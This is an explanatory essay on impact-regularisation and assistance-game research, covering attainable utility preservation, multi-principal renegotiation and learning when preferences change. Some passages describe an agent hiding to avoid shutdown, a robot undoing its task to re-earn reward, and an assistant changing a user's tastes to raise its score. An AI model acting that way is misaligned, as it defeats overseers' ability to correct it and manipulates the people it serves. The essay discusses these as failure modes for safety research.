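penalty for action *a* in state *s* = sum over all auxiliary goals *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) - *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)|

adjusted reward = main reward - *λ* × penalty / scale

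*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now and pursued that goal from then on. The scale is usually the sum of these values when the agent does nothing now, and *λ* sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose the assistant earns a reward of 1 for booking a holiday on the coast. The auxiliary goals are to book the coast, the mountains and the city, and if the assistant does nothing, it could still score 10 on each.

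| Action | Attainable afterwards (coast, mountains, city) | Penalty / scale | Adjusted reward if *λ* is 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a non-refundable deposit | 10, 4, 4 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Make a booking with a small cancellation fee | 10, 9, 9 | 0.07 | 0.96 |

The assistant chooses the second, although nobody has told it that the couple might change their minds.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, even though a more capable agent could be more useful. It counts gains because an agent about to be shut down could achieve more of its goals by hiding, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

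Comparing with doing nothing at each step also removes an incentive for an agent to undo what it was rewarded for doing. Imagine a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the penalty compared the world with one in which the robot had never acted, the robot would be penalized for as long as the vase stayed intact. It might then collect its reward and put the vase back on the belt.

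Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck permanently. They generated the auxiliary goals at random, so none was specifically about crates, and as few as five were enough. A trapped crate reduces the agent's ability to pursue many different goals, so a few random goals are likely to include some of those.

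The simplest version failed a test in which it was supposed to let itself be shut down. The shutdown came two steps later, and comparing only one step ahead showed almost no difference. Turner and colleagues suggest simulating several steps ahead. With *λ* above 1, the agent also never finished its task, because finishing ended the episode in these worlds and left it unable to pursue anything else. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts *λ* while the agent is running, which gives a guarantee about how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run.

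The method wouldn't necessarily stop the assistant from changing Ben's tastes. If none of the auxiliary goals depends on what Ben likes, the assistant's ability to achieve them stays the same when he comes to love the sea, so the change in his tastes adds nothing to the penalty.

### Tea, coffee and room to renegotiate

Turner later extended the idea to several principals. In his example, one principal wants only tea and the other wants only coffee. Their agent starts by producing one unit of each per turn. It can switch to producing two units of tea or two of coffee, but it can never switch back.

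The principals have the same beliefs, so by Harsanyi's theorem a Pareto optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. If coffee has a weight of 0.6 and tea 0.4, the mixed state is worth 1 per turn, coffee alone is worth 1.2 and tea alone 0.8. The agent therefore switches to coffee and permanently gives up tea. Unless the weights are equal, the best policy is to specialise.

This may be acceptable if the principals will never deal with each other again. But suppose the tea drinker might find a diamond, which is worthless to her and worth 1,000 to the coffee drinker. If the agent can still make tea, they can trade. She gives him the diamond, and he lets her redirect the agent to make only tea. If the agent has already specialised in coffee, the coffee drinker has nothing to offer her. He gives up one unit of coffee by keeping the agent flexible for one more turn, but a 1% chance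 of the diamond is worth 10 to him, before subtracting the coffee he would lose in the trade.

In principle, the agent could work all this out by modelling everything the principals might do with each other. Turner thinks this would require too much computation and too detailed a specification. His alternative is for the agent to act as if they will renegotiate:

reward in state *s* = *θu*₁(*s*) + (1 - *θ*)*u*₂(*s*) + *p*/(1 - *p*) × [*θV*₁(*s*) + (1 - *θ*)*V*₂(*s*)]

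Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the principals' utilities and *θ* is the first principal's weight. *V*₁(*s*) is how much the agent could achieve for the first principal if it worked only for her from state *s* onwards, and *V*₂(*s*) is the same for the second. The first two terms reward the agent for following the current agreement, and the rest reward it for staying useful to each principal. New instructions arrive at each step with probability *p*, and the agent also multiplies its discount factor by 1 - *p*.

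With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% chance of new instructions per turn, the mixed state is worth about 3.1 per turn under this formula. Specialising in coffee is worth 4.2 times coffee's weight, or about 2.5 when the weight is 0.6. The agent therefore keeps both drinks available unless one principal's weight exceeds about 0.74.

The formula comes from an assistance game in which the agent has one true objective, either tea or coffee, and will eventually find out which. Turner acknowledges that this doesn't quite match two principals who have agreed on a mixture. He also says he had spent less than twenty hours on the idea and had hardly considered more than two principals. An agent that can make tea may still refuse to let another agent make it, and its ability to serve each principal is useless if they can no longer correct it.

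He lists specifying each principal's objective among the problems the proposal doesn't address. The formula needs a utility function for each principal before it can preserve anything. If Ben's tastes change, someone also has to decide whether *V*₂ should use his original tastes or his current ones. Using the original tastes would make the assistant preserve its ability to book places he no longer likes, while using the current ones could let it increase its reward by changing his tastes.

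### Learning when preferences vary between rounds

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* proves that an assistant can do well even if a person's preference changes every round, provided the changes don't depend on what the assistant does. Each round is a small assistance game in which the person acts on her current preference, and the assistant responds and then observes their shared reward. For example, Ana might want rest, walking or museums on a given weekend, and press a button before the assistant books something.

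The paper measures success against the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, one for the person and one for the assistant. Its algorithms are guaranteed to earn about 63% (1 - 1/e) of what that pair would have earned, minus a shortfall whose average per round shrinks towards zero. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving that average takes sixteen times as many rounds, or four times as many if the person and the assistant agree on a code in advance. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a share higher than 1 - 1/e unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

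The person also has to follow an algorithm, in which she works out the best joint plan from her past preferences and carries out her part while the assistant adapts to her. Few people would do this when choosing a weekend away. The model also has only one person, so it doesn't cover the case where Ana and Ben press different buttons.

The guarantee fails if preferences can respond to what has happened so far. Suppose Ana has three possible wishes but only two buttons, and the assistant succeeds only if it guesses her wish. In hindsight, the best code ignores her rarest wish and is right at least two thirds of the time. But after seeing a button, the assistant can guess at most one wish with probability above one half. For at least one of the three wishes, it therefore succeeds at most half the time, and an adversary who knows both players' strategies can choose that wish in every round. The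 pair then falls short of the best code by at least one sixth of the rounds, however long they play.

This example compares them with the full benchmark of two thirds. They might still earn 63% of that benchmark, which is only 42%. With five wishes and four buttons, the best code is right at least 80% of the time. Since 63% of 80% is just over one half, the same argument rules out even this weaker guarantee.

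The adversary is a worst case and doesn't model persuasion. Ben's tastes may respond to his holidays, but they don't change in whatever way would most confuse the assistant. If he gradually comes to like the places he visits, an assistant could learn to predict that change.

The measure of success has a different weakness when the assistant can influence people. It scores each round by the person's preference in that round, and it compares the assistant only with policies that face the same sequence of preferences. The measure would not penalize an assistant for spending five years teaching Ben to love the sea, because the policies in the comparison would face the same changed tastes.
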